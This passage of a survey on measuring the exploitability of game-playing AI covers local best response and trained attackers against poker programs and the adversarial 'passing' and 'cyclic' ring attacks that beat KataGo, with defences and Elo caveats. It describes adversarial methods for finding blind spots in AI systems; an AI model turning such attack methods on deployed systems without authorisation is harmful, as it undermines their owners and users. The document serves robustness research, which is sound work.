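A program can also do better in one column and worse in the other. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than the programs of 2008 but was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved the abstraction in separate fragments, which let them distinguish hands more finely but removed any guarantee about the worst case. CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011 but did no better against Cepheus. Finding these differences took a great many hands, because an ordinary match of 100,000 hands has a margin of error of 31 mbb/h, which is larger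 than any loss in the table.

People did much worse against Cepheus than the programs did. Visitors to its website played more than 3.5 million hands and lost 170 mbb/h on average. To avoid mistaking lucky players for strong ones, Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 visitors who had played at least 500 hands, using half of each player's hands for the ranking and the other half to measure losses. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/h, about four times as much as Polaris 2008. These visitors were not necessarily professionals, but the comparison is consistent with Polaris being better than people at ordinary play yet exploitable for more than 200 mbb/h.

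## No-limit hold'em, where exploitability is bounded from below

In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any number of chips up to everything she has left. The cards and the four betting rounds are the same as in limit hold'em, but the choice of bet sizes makes the game much larger. In the version used in computer poker competitions, both players start each hand with 200 big blinds, and the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, about 10¹⁴⁶ times as many as limit hold'em. Computing the exact best response in limit hold'em already took 76 processor-days, and no known shortcut comes close to offsetting the increase in size.

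Researchers therefore look for opponents that beat a program by as much as possible. If the players alternate seats, the average winnings of any opponent who follows the rules and sees only her own cards are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because the best response would win at least as much. The bound may be far below the true value, because a weak opponent may win little even from a very exploitable program. Researchers have no practical way to bound the exploitability of a full-sized program from above.

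### Local best response

The most widely used opponent of this kind is local best response, which Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. It can look up what the program would do with any hand in any situation, but not which hand the program holds.

Local best response starts by giving the same probability to every two-card hand the program might have. Each time the program acts, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would act this way with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the program always raises with two aces but raises with a seven and a two only one time in ten. After a raise, any particular pair of aces is ten times as likely as any particular seven and two. These probabilities are exact, since local best response does not merge similar hands.

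On its own turn, it first works out w, its chance of winning if nobody bets again, by dealing out every possible combination of the remaining public cards. If calling costs c chips, a call is worth

w × pot − (1 − w) × c

For each bet size it considers, it then computes f, the chance that the program folds, and w′, its chance of beating the hands that don't fold. Calling and raising by b more chips is worth

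f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)]

It picks the option with the highest value, and folds if nothing is worth more than zero.

Suppose all the public cards are out, the pot holds 100 chips, and nobody has bet in this round. The program has a weak hand with probability 30%, a medium hand with probability 50% and a strong hand with probability 20%. Local best response can beat only the weak hands, so a check is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 chips. If it bets 100, the program will fold all its weak hands and four fifths of its medium ones, which is 70% of the time, and win whenever it calls. The bet is worth

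0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (0 × 200 − 1 × 100) = 40

and local best response bluffs. If the program folded only half of its medium hands, the bluff would be worth 10 chips and checking would be better.

Local best response looks one action ahead and assumes that both players check or call from then on. That assumption is usually false, but the bound still holds because it is what local best response wins by playing hands to the end, so a bad assumption can only make the bound lower.

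The test needs the cooperation of the program's owner because it has to look up the program's choices for every hand the program might hold. It doesn't need the whole strategy in advance, so it can also be used on programs that compute their strategy during play, which usually solve for all possible hands at once. Lisý and Bowling estimate that testing such a program with n bet sizes takes about n + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary match.

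### The competition programs

The top three programs in the no-limit event of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were very close. Carnegie Mellon University's Baby Tartanian8 won, beating Eric Jackson's Slumbot by 12 mbb/h. Act1 lost to those two by an average of 17 mbb/h. All three programs played a strategy computed for an abstraction, a simplified version of the game that merged similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of those sizes.

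Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1 and two older programs from the University of Alberta. The last column of the table is for Full Cards, which distinguishes every hand but models only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all in. It plays with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. The figures show how much local best response won, in mbb/h, under different restrictions on its own play. Where it bet only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the first two.

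| Options for local best response | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| The program's own bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
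| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/h. After allowing for luck, Lisý and Bowling put the exploitability of all four competition programs above 3,180 mbb/h, more than four times as much. Slumbot's loss of 4,020 mbb/h amounts to a full stack of 200 big blinds every fifty hands. In limit hold'em, the exploitability of the winning programs of 2010 was at most 56% of what a player loses by always folding. Limit rules restrict how much a player can lose on a bad decision, whereas a single bad call in no-limit can lose the player's whole stack.

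Even when local best response was not allowed to bet or raise, Hyperborean 2013 lost more to it than it would have lost by folding every hand. Local best response won that much simply by choosing well when to fold.

Local best response won the most when it waited until the later rounds to bet. When it could choose among 56 bet sizes in every round, it won only 619 mbb/h from Hyperborean 2013, but it won eight times as much when it checked or called through the first two rounds. It is greedy, so it tends to make a large bet as soon as one looks profitable. The program then folds before it has put much money in the pot, or the chips go in before local best response has learned much about the program's hand.

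Most of the loss came from merging hands. When local best response used only bet sizes in the Hyperborean programs' abstractions, the programs never had to interpret an unfamiliar bet, but they still lost more than 4,700 mbb/h. Adding other sizes raised the loss a little for the 2013 program and not at all for the 2014 one.

Act1 had the lowest bound of the four programs, although it had lost to Slumbot in the competition. Baby Tartanian8 was not tested because its developers could not support the test in time. They had removed much of the randomness from its strategy to fit the competition's disk space limit, and Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too.

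### When local best response loses

Full Cards is useful for checking local best response because its exact exploitability is known when the opponent is limited to the same four actions. Such an opponent can win at most 90 mbb/h, but local best response lost 536 mbb/h using those actions. Exploitability is never negative, so a loss gives no information about how exploitable the program is.

The same program, Full Cards, lost 2,403 mbb/h when local best response could use 56 bet sizes, though a test limited to the four actions it knew would have found no weakness. With only a minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and an all-in bet, local best response still won 1,849 mbb/h. Full Cards interpreted each unfamiliar bet as the nearest one it knew. When it instead chose at random between nearby sizes, it still lost 1,981 mbb/h.

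Lisý and Bowling also tried the method on very simple players. One of them always calls, whatever its cards. The best response waits until all the public cards are out and goes all-in if it is more likely than not to be ahead. It does this in half of all hands and wins three quarters of them, so with stacks of 200 big blinds it earns

½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

Local best response won 34 when it could bet in every round and 49 when it bet only in the last two. When it could only fold or call, it won nothing, although its opponent played about as badly as possible.

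Timbers and colleagues point out that local best response sometimes won less with a larger set of bets, even though it could have ignored the extra ones. Researchers therefore have to try several settings and keep the highest lower bound.

### DeepStack, Libratus and their successors

Lisý and Bowling concluded that closely approximating an equilibrium in no-limit hold'em would take a fundamentally different approach from solving one abstraction in advance. Depth-limited solving replaced the single precomputed abstraction. At each decision, the program solves the next part of the game for the actual cards and bets, and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth where that part ends.

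DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report that it won 492 mbb/h over about 45,000 hands. They also tested it with local best response, which lost by more than 350 mbb/h in every setting they tried. DeepStack did far better on this test than Slumbot, and it clearly lacks the faults that made the competition programs so easy to beat. But the test found no lower bound above zero, so DeepStack's exploitability could still be 10 mbb/h or 1,000.

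Libratus won 147 mbb/h from four leading specialists over 120,000 hands in January 2017. *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how it combined a precomputed strategy with solving during play. Between sessions, it added responses to bet sizes the specialists had used against it. Brown and Sandholm computed exact exploitability for their solving methods in smaller versions of hold'em, but published no local best response result for Libratus itself.

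ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2020, beat local best response by about 880 mbb/h. Local best response would have lost less by folding every hand, so it was a bad opponent for ReBeL. Student of Games, a DeepMind program that also plays chess and Go, beat local best response by about 430 mbb/h. Exact exploitability is available for both programs only in small games, such as Liar's Dice for ReBeL and Leduc poker for Student of Games.

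Timbers and colleagues describe DeepStack and Libratus as strong because the programs beat professionals and use methods guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. That guarantee applies as computation grows and estimation errors shrink to zero, so it does not show how far a program is from equilibrium after the few seconds it spends on a decision.

### Stronger attacks on Slumbot

A better attack needs a better estimate of what happens after the next action. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, by Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, gets this estimate from the same kind of neural network that depth-limited programs use. Its method, continual depth-limited best response, solves the next few actions with the program's strategy held fixed, so it can exploit any mistakes there. Beyond those actions, it assumes that both sides play an equilibrium. It repeats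 this from the new position after each action.

If the network's estimates were perfect, this method would never do worse than the game value, a guarantee that local best response lacks. In Leduc poker, Milec and colleagues made a series of opponents by stopping counterfactual regret minimization after more and more iterations. Against opponents trained for 34 or more iterations, local best response could no longer make a profit, but the new method could. Looking further ahead usually helped, but not always, because exploiting an early mistake may mean missing a larger one later.

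Against an opponent in Leduc poker who plays at random, the method found 74% of the best response's winnings when it looked one action ahead and 97% when it looked five ahead. The most profitable equilibrium strategy would have won only 33%.

Timbers and colleagues instead train the attacker. When the program's strategy is fixed, exploiting it is a one-player problem that reinforcement learning can try to solve. Their attacker combines a neural network with tree search, much as AlphaZero does. In games with hidden cards, each simulation starts by drawing a hand for the program from the exact probabilities given its actions so far. The attacker never sees the real hand, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

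The trained attacker was tested against players whose exploitability could be calculated. With a neural network, it found between 86% and 93% of their exploitability in Leduc poker and between 94% and 97% in Liar's Dice. In hold'em, it found 99% against a random player, where local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the trained attacker found 69% and local best response found 99%. Local best response assumes that its opponent will keep calling, which is true of this player.

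Training an attacker is slow. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, compared with 30 microseconds for the exact calculation. The training also has to be repeated for every new program, whereas the continual method can use one network against any opponent.

Slumbot is the only strong no-limit program on which researchers have compared all three attacks. Jackson had updated it since 2016, and Milec and colleagues used the newer version. The trained attacker had won 1,259 mbb/h, but its developers gave no margin of error. Local best response won 1,388 ± 150, and the continual method won 1,774 ± 137. All three used only the four basic actions.

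Local best response had won 4,020 from the 2016 version, so the newer Slumbot is at least harder to exploit in the same way. Waiting until the last two rounds, which had been very effective before, no longer helped. But the new lower bound is still more than twice what a player loses by always folding, and bets outside the four basic actions might raise it further, as they did for Full Cards.

Such losses probably have other causes besides merging hands and fixing the bet sizes in advance. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a network that does neither. For each situation, it learns a few typical bet sizes, how much to vary them and how often to use each one. After four days of self-play on a single graphics card, it was level with Slumbot, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h over 900,000 hands.

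Kubíček and colleagues report a result of −1,623 ± 159 for local best response against this program. They don't say whose winnings this is, but it is more likely the program's loss, since local best response could have limited its own losses to 750 by folding every hand. If so, the program resembles Slumbot in its worst case as well as in matches, although its strategy comes from a neural network rather than an abstraction. The program plays without search, so the result does not apply to programs like DeepStack.

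### GTO Wizard

GTO Wizard AI, owned by a company that makes study tools for poker players, is the strongest no-limit program that outside researchers can play against. Like DeepStack, it computes its strategy during play. In 2022, it beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 competition, by 194 ± 41 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. Since March 2026, researchers have been able to test their own programs against it through the GTO Wizard Benchmark.

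Provost and colleagues write that GTO Wizard AI plays with close to zero exploitability, but they report no measurement of its exploitability, either with local best response or with a trained attacker. Their evidence is the match against Slumbot and the program's design, which lets it handle any bet size without treating it as a different size.

The match is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The continual method won 1,774 mbb/h against Slumbot. GTO Wizard AI won about a ninth of that, which is what we would expect from a program close to equilibrium if the two versions of Slumbot were similar. But a program with serious weaknesses could have won just as much, because Slumbot doesn't search for them. In limit hold'em, some programs were several times as exploitable as others with similar results against Cepheus.

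The design is somewhat better evidence, since it removes the faults that caused the competition programs' largest losses. But the neural network can still make errors, and nobody outside the company can look up its choices for every hand. The company could run local best response itself, which would disprove the claim if it won by a large margin but would not confirm the claim if it lost.

Luck strongly affects the result of a poker hand, so the benchmark adjusts for it using a method called AIVAT. AIVAT estimates how much the cards and GTO Wizard AI's random choices helped or hurt the visiting player, then subtracts that amount from the player's result. The adjustment does not favour either side on average, and it cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten. It makes the match result more precise, but the result still doesn't measure exploitability. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt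 to its opponents, so the benchmark detects value mistakes but not frequency mistakes.

GTO Wizard has tested all the major language models, and none has won, according to its *AI Poker Leaderboard*. The best result in the March tests was a loss of 160 mbb/h by GPT-5.3. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) measured a loss of 132 for GPT-5.5 in the spring, which fell to 57 when they gave it advice from expert players for each situation and restricted it to reasonable actions. Both losses are smaller than Slumbot's 194, but the language models may well be more exploitable than Slumbot. Provost and colleagues found that they mix their actions too little. For example, when facing a raise before the first public cards, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best hands, so an observant opponent could simply fold whenever it did.

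### Trained attackers in chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues designed their method to work in other games too, and tried it on their own versions of AlphaZero for chess and Go. The attacker played against the full program, including its search, but used only the program's policy network to predict its moves. Each experiment took a day on 68 of Google's specialised chips.

In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of the program, trained for 50,000 updates, but failed against versions trained for 100,000 or more. The researchers suspect that it never won a game against these later versions and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest starting the attacker from a network already trained on the program's own games instead of from random settings.

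The failure is weak evidence about strong chess programs. With search, this version of AlphaZero could beat Stockfish at level 5 but not at any higher level, and its policy network alone could not beat level 0. The attacker also played chess poorly in some respects, drawing about a tenth of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

The Go program was stronger. Its policy network, without any search, won every game against Pachi and GNU Go, two older open-source programs. The attacker still learned to beat the Go program reliably, however many simulations the program used. More simulations only made the attacker take longer to find a winning method.

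The attacker won by exploiting how computers score Go. A game ends when both players pass. People then agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not be saved, and remove them before counting. Most Go software counts the position with every stone still on the board, so a player has to capture dead stones before passing. The attacker kept playing until the board was nearly full. AlphaZero then passed, still predicting a win, and lost on the count. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win.

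Timbers and colleagues traced the mistake through the search. The policy network gave passing such a low probability that the search did not consider it until the end of the game. The network then estimated that passing was certain to win. In one case, a longer search corrected the estimate from 1.0 to 0.23, where 0 is a loss and 1 a win. But the search had already visited the pass so often that AlphaZero still chose it, because it plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest estimate.

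They suspect the program had encountered such positions only early in training and had since forgotten how they end. In their view, the attacker did not outplay AlphaZero at ordinary Go. They compare the attacker's method to getting an image classifier to label random noise as a dog, rather than a real dog as a car.

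## Trained opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Timbers and colleagues attacked their own version of AlphaZero, which has never played against people. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, which anyone can download and which professionals use to analyse their games. Wang's team trained opponents, called adversaries, that win almost every game when KataGo runs at settings far above human strength, even though beginners can beat these adversaries.

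### How the adversaries learned

An adversary plays by the ordinary rules, and its only advantage is practice against a frozen copy of KataGo. It can give the copy's neural network any position and read the move probabilities and the estimated result, but has no access to the numbers inside the network.

KataGo learned from games against itself, whereas the adversary plays all its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to play like KataGo.

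When it searches, the adversary uses its own network for its own moves and, like Timbers and colleagues' attacker, its opponent's policy network for the replies. This models KataGo perfectly if KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength if it searches. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search for every reply in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. They mostly used the faster method, with 600 visits for each of the adversary's moves.

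An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved on to a later version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat KataGo's strongest 2022 network playing without search, they let KataGo search with 2 visits per move, then 4, and kept raising the number until it reached 131,072.

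Training the strongest adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, at most 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,881 days. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million. An earlier version, trained for about half as long, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Wang and colleagues were looking for a specific weakness in KataGo. The amount of computation used to train their adversary matters because anyone with enough computers could beat KataGo by training a better Go program instead. The clearest sign of a specific weakness is that the adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

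### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It takes one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest, where KataGo is much stronger. As in Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero, the win depends on computer scoring, which generally leaves dead stones on the board. The matches used Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, which give neither player points for an empty area that touches both colours. The scattered stones therefore keep KataGo from scoring the empty areas they touch. When KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary also passes, which ends the game with the adversary ahead.

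KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 test games. After its final move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The network predicted a win by 135 points on average, but KataGo lost by an average of 86.

Some critics suspected that KataGo was passing where a person would, because it treated the scattered stones as dead. KataGo has optional settings that make it do this against people, but Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched these off and that KataGo had trained on the rules they used. KataGo therefore made a real mistake under the rules of the match, though the mistake reveals little about how well it plays Go as people play it.

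The passing attack also mostly stops working when KataGo searches even a little. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the standard adversary. An adversary that simulated KataGo's full search won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16 visits.

To rule out such wins, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its own completely safe territory. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The restricted KataGo was almost as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted version. However, the ban created a new weakness. One adversary learned to set up standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass.

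### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the restricted KataGo. This adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to passing or scoring.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with no liberties is captured and comes off the board. The adversary builds a small group inside KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties, and captures it.

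In one typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The adversary started its small inner group on move 20 and began surrounding the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere until the ring was lost. In such games, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

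| KataGo's visits per move | Passing | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Restricted | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Restricted | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unrestricted | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Unrestricted | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Unrestricted | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate from a chain of rating comparisons that this KataGo network plays like a weak professional when it doesn't use search, and becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is more than 600 points above that of the best human player. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

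More search helps. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each that it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But an adversary trained against deeper search sets its traps further ahead. KataGo's decisive mistake came about six moves before the capture in games it lost with 1,600 visits, and about eight moves before in games with ten million. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move every time.

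The adversary's results were best when its search used between 128 and 600 visits. More search did not help and may have made them worse.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search modeled its opponent as KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies. A player as weak as the adversary should win no games against either program. One of the researchers calculated that somebody who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would have a rating in the world's top 250.

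A Go novice on the team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The adversary then played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and received a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In all these games its search modelled its human opponents as KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

People can carry out the attack without a computer's help during the game. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned it from the adversary's game records. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each as well. Other players have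 since used ring attacks against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

### Why rings cause trouble

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post from early 2023. KataGo's convolutional network moves information across the board one point at a time, so to count the liberties of a long group, it has to pass partial totals along the stones. If the total from the east is 3 and the next stone has one liberty of its own, the network can pass a total of 4 to the west.

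This works for any group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can travel round, so the network counts the same liberties again and overestimates the group's safety. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger come up in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right.

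Experiments support part of this explanation. Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions in which changing a stone or two broke the ring. The change made almost no difference to the score or the best move, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network they examined, layer 26 produces 256 maps of the board, and two or three of these differed strongly between the intact ring and the broken one. The same maps had changed in a later network that had been trained on ring positions. However, these maps may only reflect an error that begins in an earlier layer.

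Other evidence suggests that convolution is not the main cause. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program whose network is a transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single step. With enough search, it played at about the level of the top professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it also misjudged rings. In an 11×11 position that Black was winning, it estimated White's chance of winning at 80% with 512 visits. Swapping one stone broke the ring, and the estimate correctly fell to 2%.

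Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to deal with a threatened ring of stones. They acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem. Wu's point about rare positions would apply to either design.

As training made the transformer stronger, it lost more often to the original adversary, and so did a small convolutional network trained for comparison. Wang and colleagues likewise found that an adversary good at beating the latest KataGo did poorly against a very early version. The early version did not seem to recognize the trap any better, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of these happened to save the group.

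### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where a ring attack was under way, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

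Tseng and colleagues then attacked KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024. Against the December network, they found a ring attack and a new "gift" attack that does not involve a ring. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It could normally capture one stone in return, but here that would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network then lost only 3% of games to the ring adversary and none of 200 to the gift adversary, but a newly trained ring adversary beat it 75% of the time.

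Researchers also tried a more thorough defence. They trained the 2022 network on a mixture of self-play and games against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. With a moderate amount of search, each network learned to beat every adversary it had already faced. Playing at 4,096 visits, the final network still lost more than half its games to an adversary trained specifically against it.

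| Network under attack | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
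| Nine rounds of defence | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The transformer's figure is high because the transformer itself was trained only briefly.

The attacks vary in the size and location of the ring and in the shape of the small group inside it. A person who knows how to stop one attack can stop them all, usually by capturing the inner group in time. The networks learned to handle particular versions of the trap but not the general rule.

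With the defences, attacks need more compute to reach the same win rate and often work less well against deep search. Defensive training lowered the nine-round network's strength in ordinary play by an estimated 107 Elo points, though it was still far stronger than any person. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 processor-days, compared with 282 for the defending networks, which limited how many attacks the network could learn from.

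Pelrine reproduced several of the new attacks by hand. One took him more than twenty attempts against the December 2023 network with 512 visits. Another, with a larger ring, worked on the third attempt against the same network with 4,096 visits.

In May 2024, KataGo's developers released the first of a larger and stronger series of networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because their software could not run them. The developers released a new version of the program in April 2025 and have since added support for transformers. No one seems to have published a test of new attacks on the networks of 2025 and 2026. Those networks may have improved, but another successful attack would not be surprising, because KataGo's networks of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 all resisted earlier attacks and then lost many games to new ones.

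### What the win rates prove

Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let the two players take Black equally often. The game value then averages one half, whichever colour wins under perfect play. An adversary that wins 97.3% of games therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least

0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473

The highest possible value is 0.5, so the 2022 network did almost as badly as possible even with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, the opponent's 36 wins in 50 games give a lower bound of 0.22, or about 0.08 after allowing for luck in so few games.

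Some of the later results are weaker evidence of exploitability. A copy of the nine-round network would win half its games against the original, so an adversary's 42% win rate doesn't establish a lower bound on exploitability above zero. The games still show serious value mistakes, because KataGo repeatedly loses huge groups that an amateur could have saved.

An attack can fail against a network that is still vulnerable, as happened with the nine-round network. Tseng and colleagues trained two other adversaries against it, which won 81% and 91% of games when it had 512 visits. When it had 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%, and further training did not seem to help. But the adversary from the ninth round won 59% of its games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

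Progress in training is also hard to predict. The original adversary hardly improved for several hundred processor-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 processor-days. A year later, Tseng and colleagues trained the same adversary for 293 more processor-days and won 75% of games against a network that had trained on attack positions for much longer. The comparison is loose because the two networks had different designs, but it suggests that the computation needed for one attack is a poor guide to how much the next will need.

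Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had previously exploited its weakness involving rings of stones.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of nearly perfect play when there is another reason to expect such play. The original adversary won with rings only on boards of at least 12×12. On an 8×8 board, KataGo can work out most of the best opening lines, and Wu considers the game "tentatively (non-rigorously) solved". The lack of ring attacks on 8×8 may well mean that KataGo has few mistakes left to exploit at that size, although the adversaries also trained very little on small boards.

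### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the best Go programs are not superhuman if a strong amateur can beat them. The post originally called Go "unsolved", but its author dropped the word after readers pointed out that solving a game means proving its outcome under perfect play.

One reader objected that the credit belongs to the computer that found the attack, using a good part of the amount of computation that went into training KataGo. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. The reader thought that millions of practice games against a perfect copy of the opponent went well beyond normal preparation. The author cared more that the method is simple enough for a person to remember and apply in many positions.

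Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter test than match results. An observer who knows everything about the game can hand control to a person of ordinary skill at any point, and the program fails if that person would consistently and deliberately do much better. Every Go program they examined fails, because an amateur could defend against the attacks virtually every time.

KataGo is still superhuman by the usual definition, because opponents who play normally almost never create the positions it misjudges. Tseng and colleagues estimate that even with 64 visits per move, its December 2023 and May 2024 networks are stronger than the highest-rated human player in history. When the leading professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in 2026, he received a two-stone handicap.

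The two sides mostly agree on the facts. KataGo is better than people at winning games against opponents who try to play well, but it does not play better than people in every position. It is also at a disadvantage because a fixed program can lose the same way repeatedly until somebody retrains it, whereas a professional who lost a ring of stones once would watch for rings in the next game.

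## What an Elo rating leaves out

An Elo rating depends on a program's average result, so it doesn't measure exploitability, which depends on the result against the opponent the program does worst against. An opponent that wins 97% of its games against KataGo would hardly lower KataGo's rating. Suppose a program scores 90% against each of 99 equally strong opponents, which puts its rating 382 points above theirs. An adversary then joins the pool, loses to all 99, and beats the program 97% of the time. If everyone plays everyone else equally often, the program's lead over the 99 falls by only about 18 points.

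### Three players who beat each other in a circle

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings settle when each player's total score equals the total that the formula predicts. Only the totals matter, so very different sets of results can produce the same ratings.

Suppose player A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C scores 75% against A. Each player averages 50%, so all three get the same rating. The Elo formula then predicts a 50% score in every pairing, but each player scores only 25% against one of the others. If the game value is one half, each player has an exploitability of at least 0.25, and an opponent outside the pool might exploit it more.

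If an exact copy of C is added, B has two opponents it usually beats, and A has two that usually beat it. Once the ratings settle, B is about 88 points above A, and the formula predicts that B will score 62% against A, although B still scores 25%.

Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a program's rating can rise whenever somebody adds copies of an opponent it beats. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains Go programs, gives Elo ratings only as supplementary information for this reason. Fixing one player's rating as a reference point does not prevent this.

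### How draws compress the scale

Suppose that an engine loses a share p of its games against a perfect player and draws the rest. The perfect player scores p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2. Putting this score into the Elo formula and solving for the difference in ratings gives

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀((1 + p)/(1 − p))

| Share of games the engine loses | Perfect player's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
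| 1% | 50.5% | 3 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 20% | 60% | 70 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |

An engine that loses 5% of its games against an opponent and draws the rest is rated only 17 points below that opponent. Two players who never draw would have the same gap if one won 52.5% of their games, and most people would call them evenly matched. Halving the engine's losses might take years of work and would raise its rating by about 9 points.

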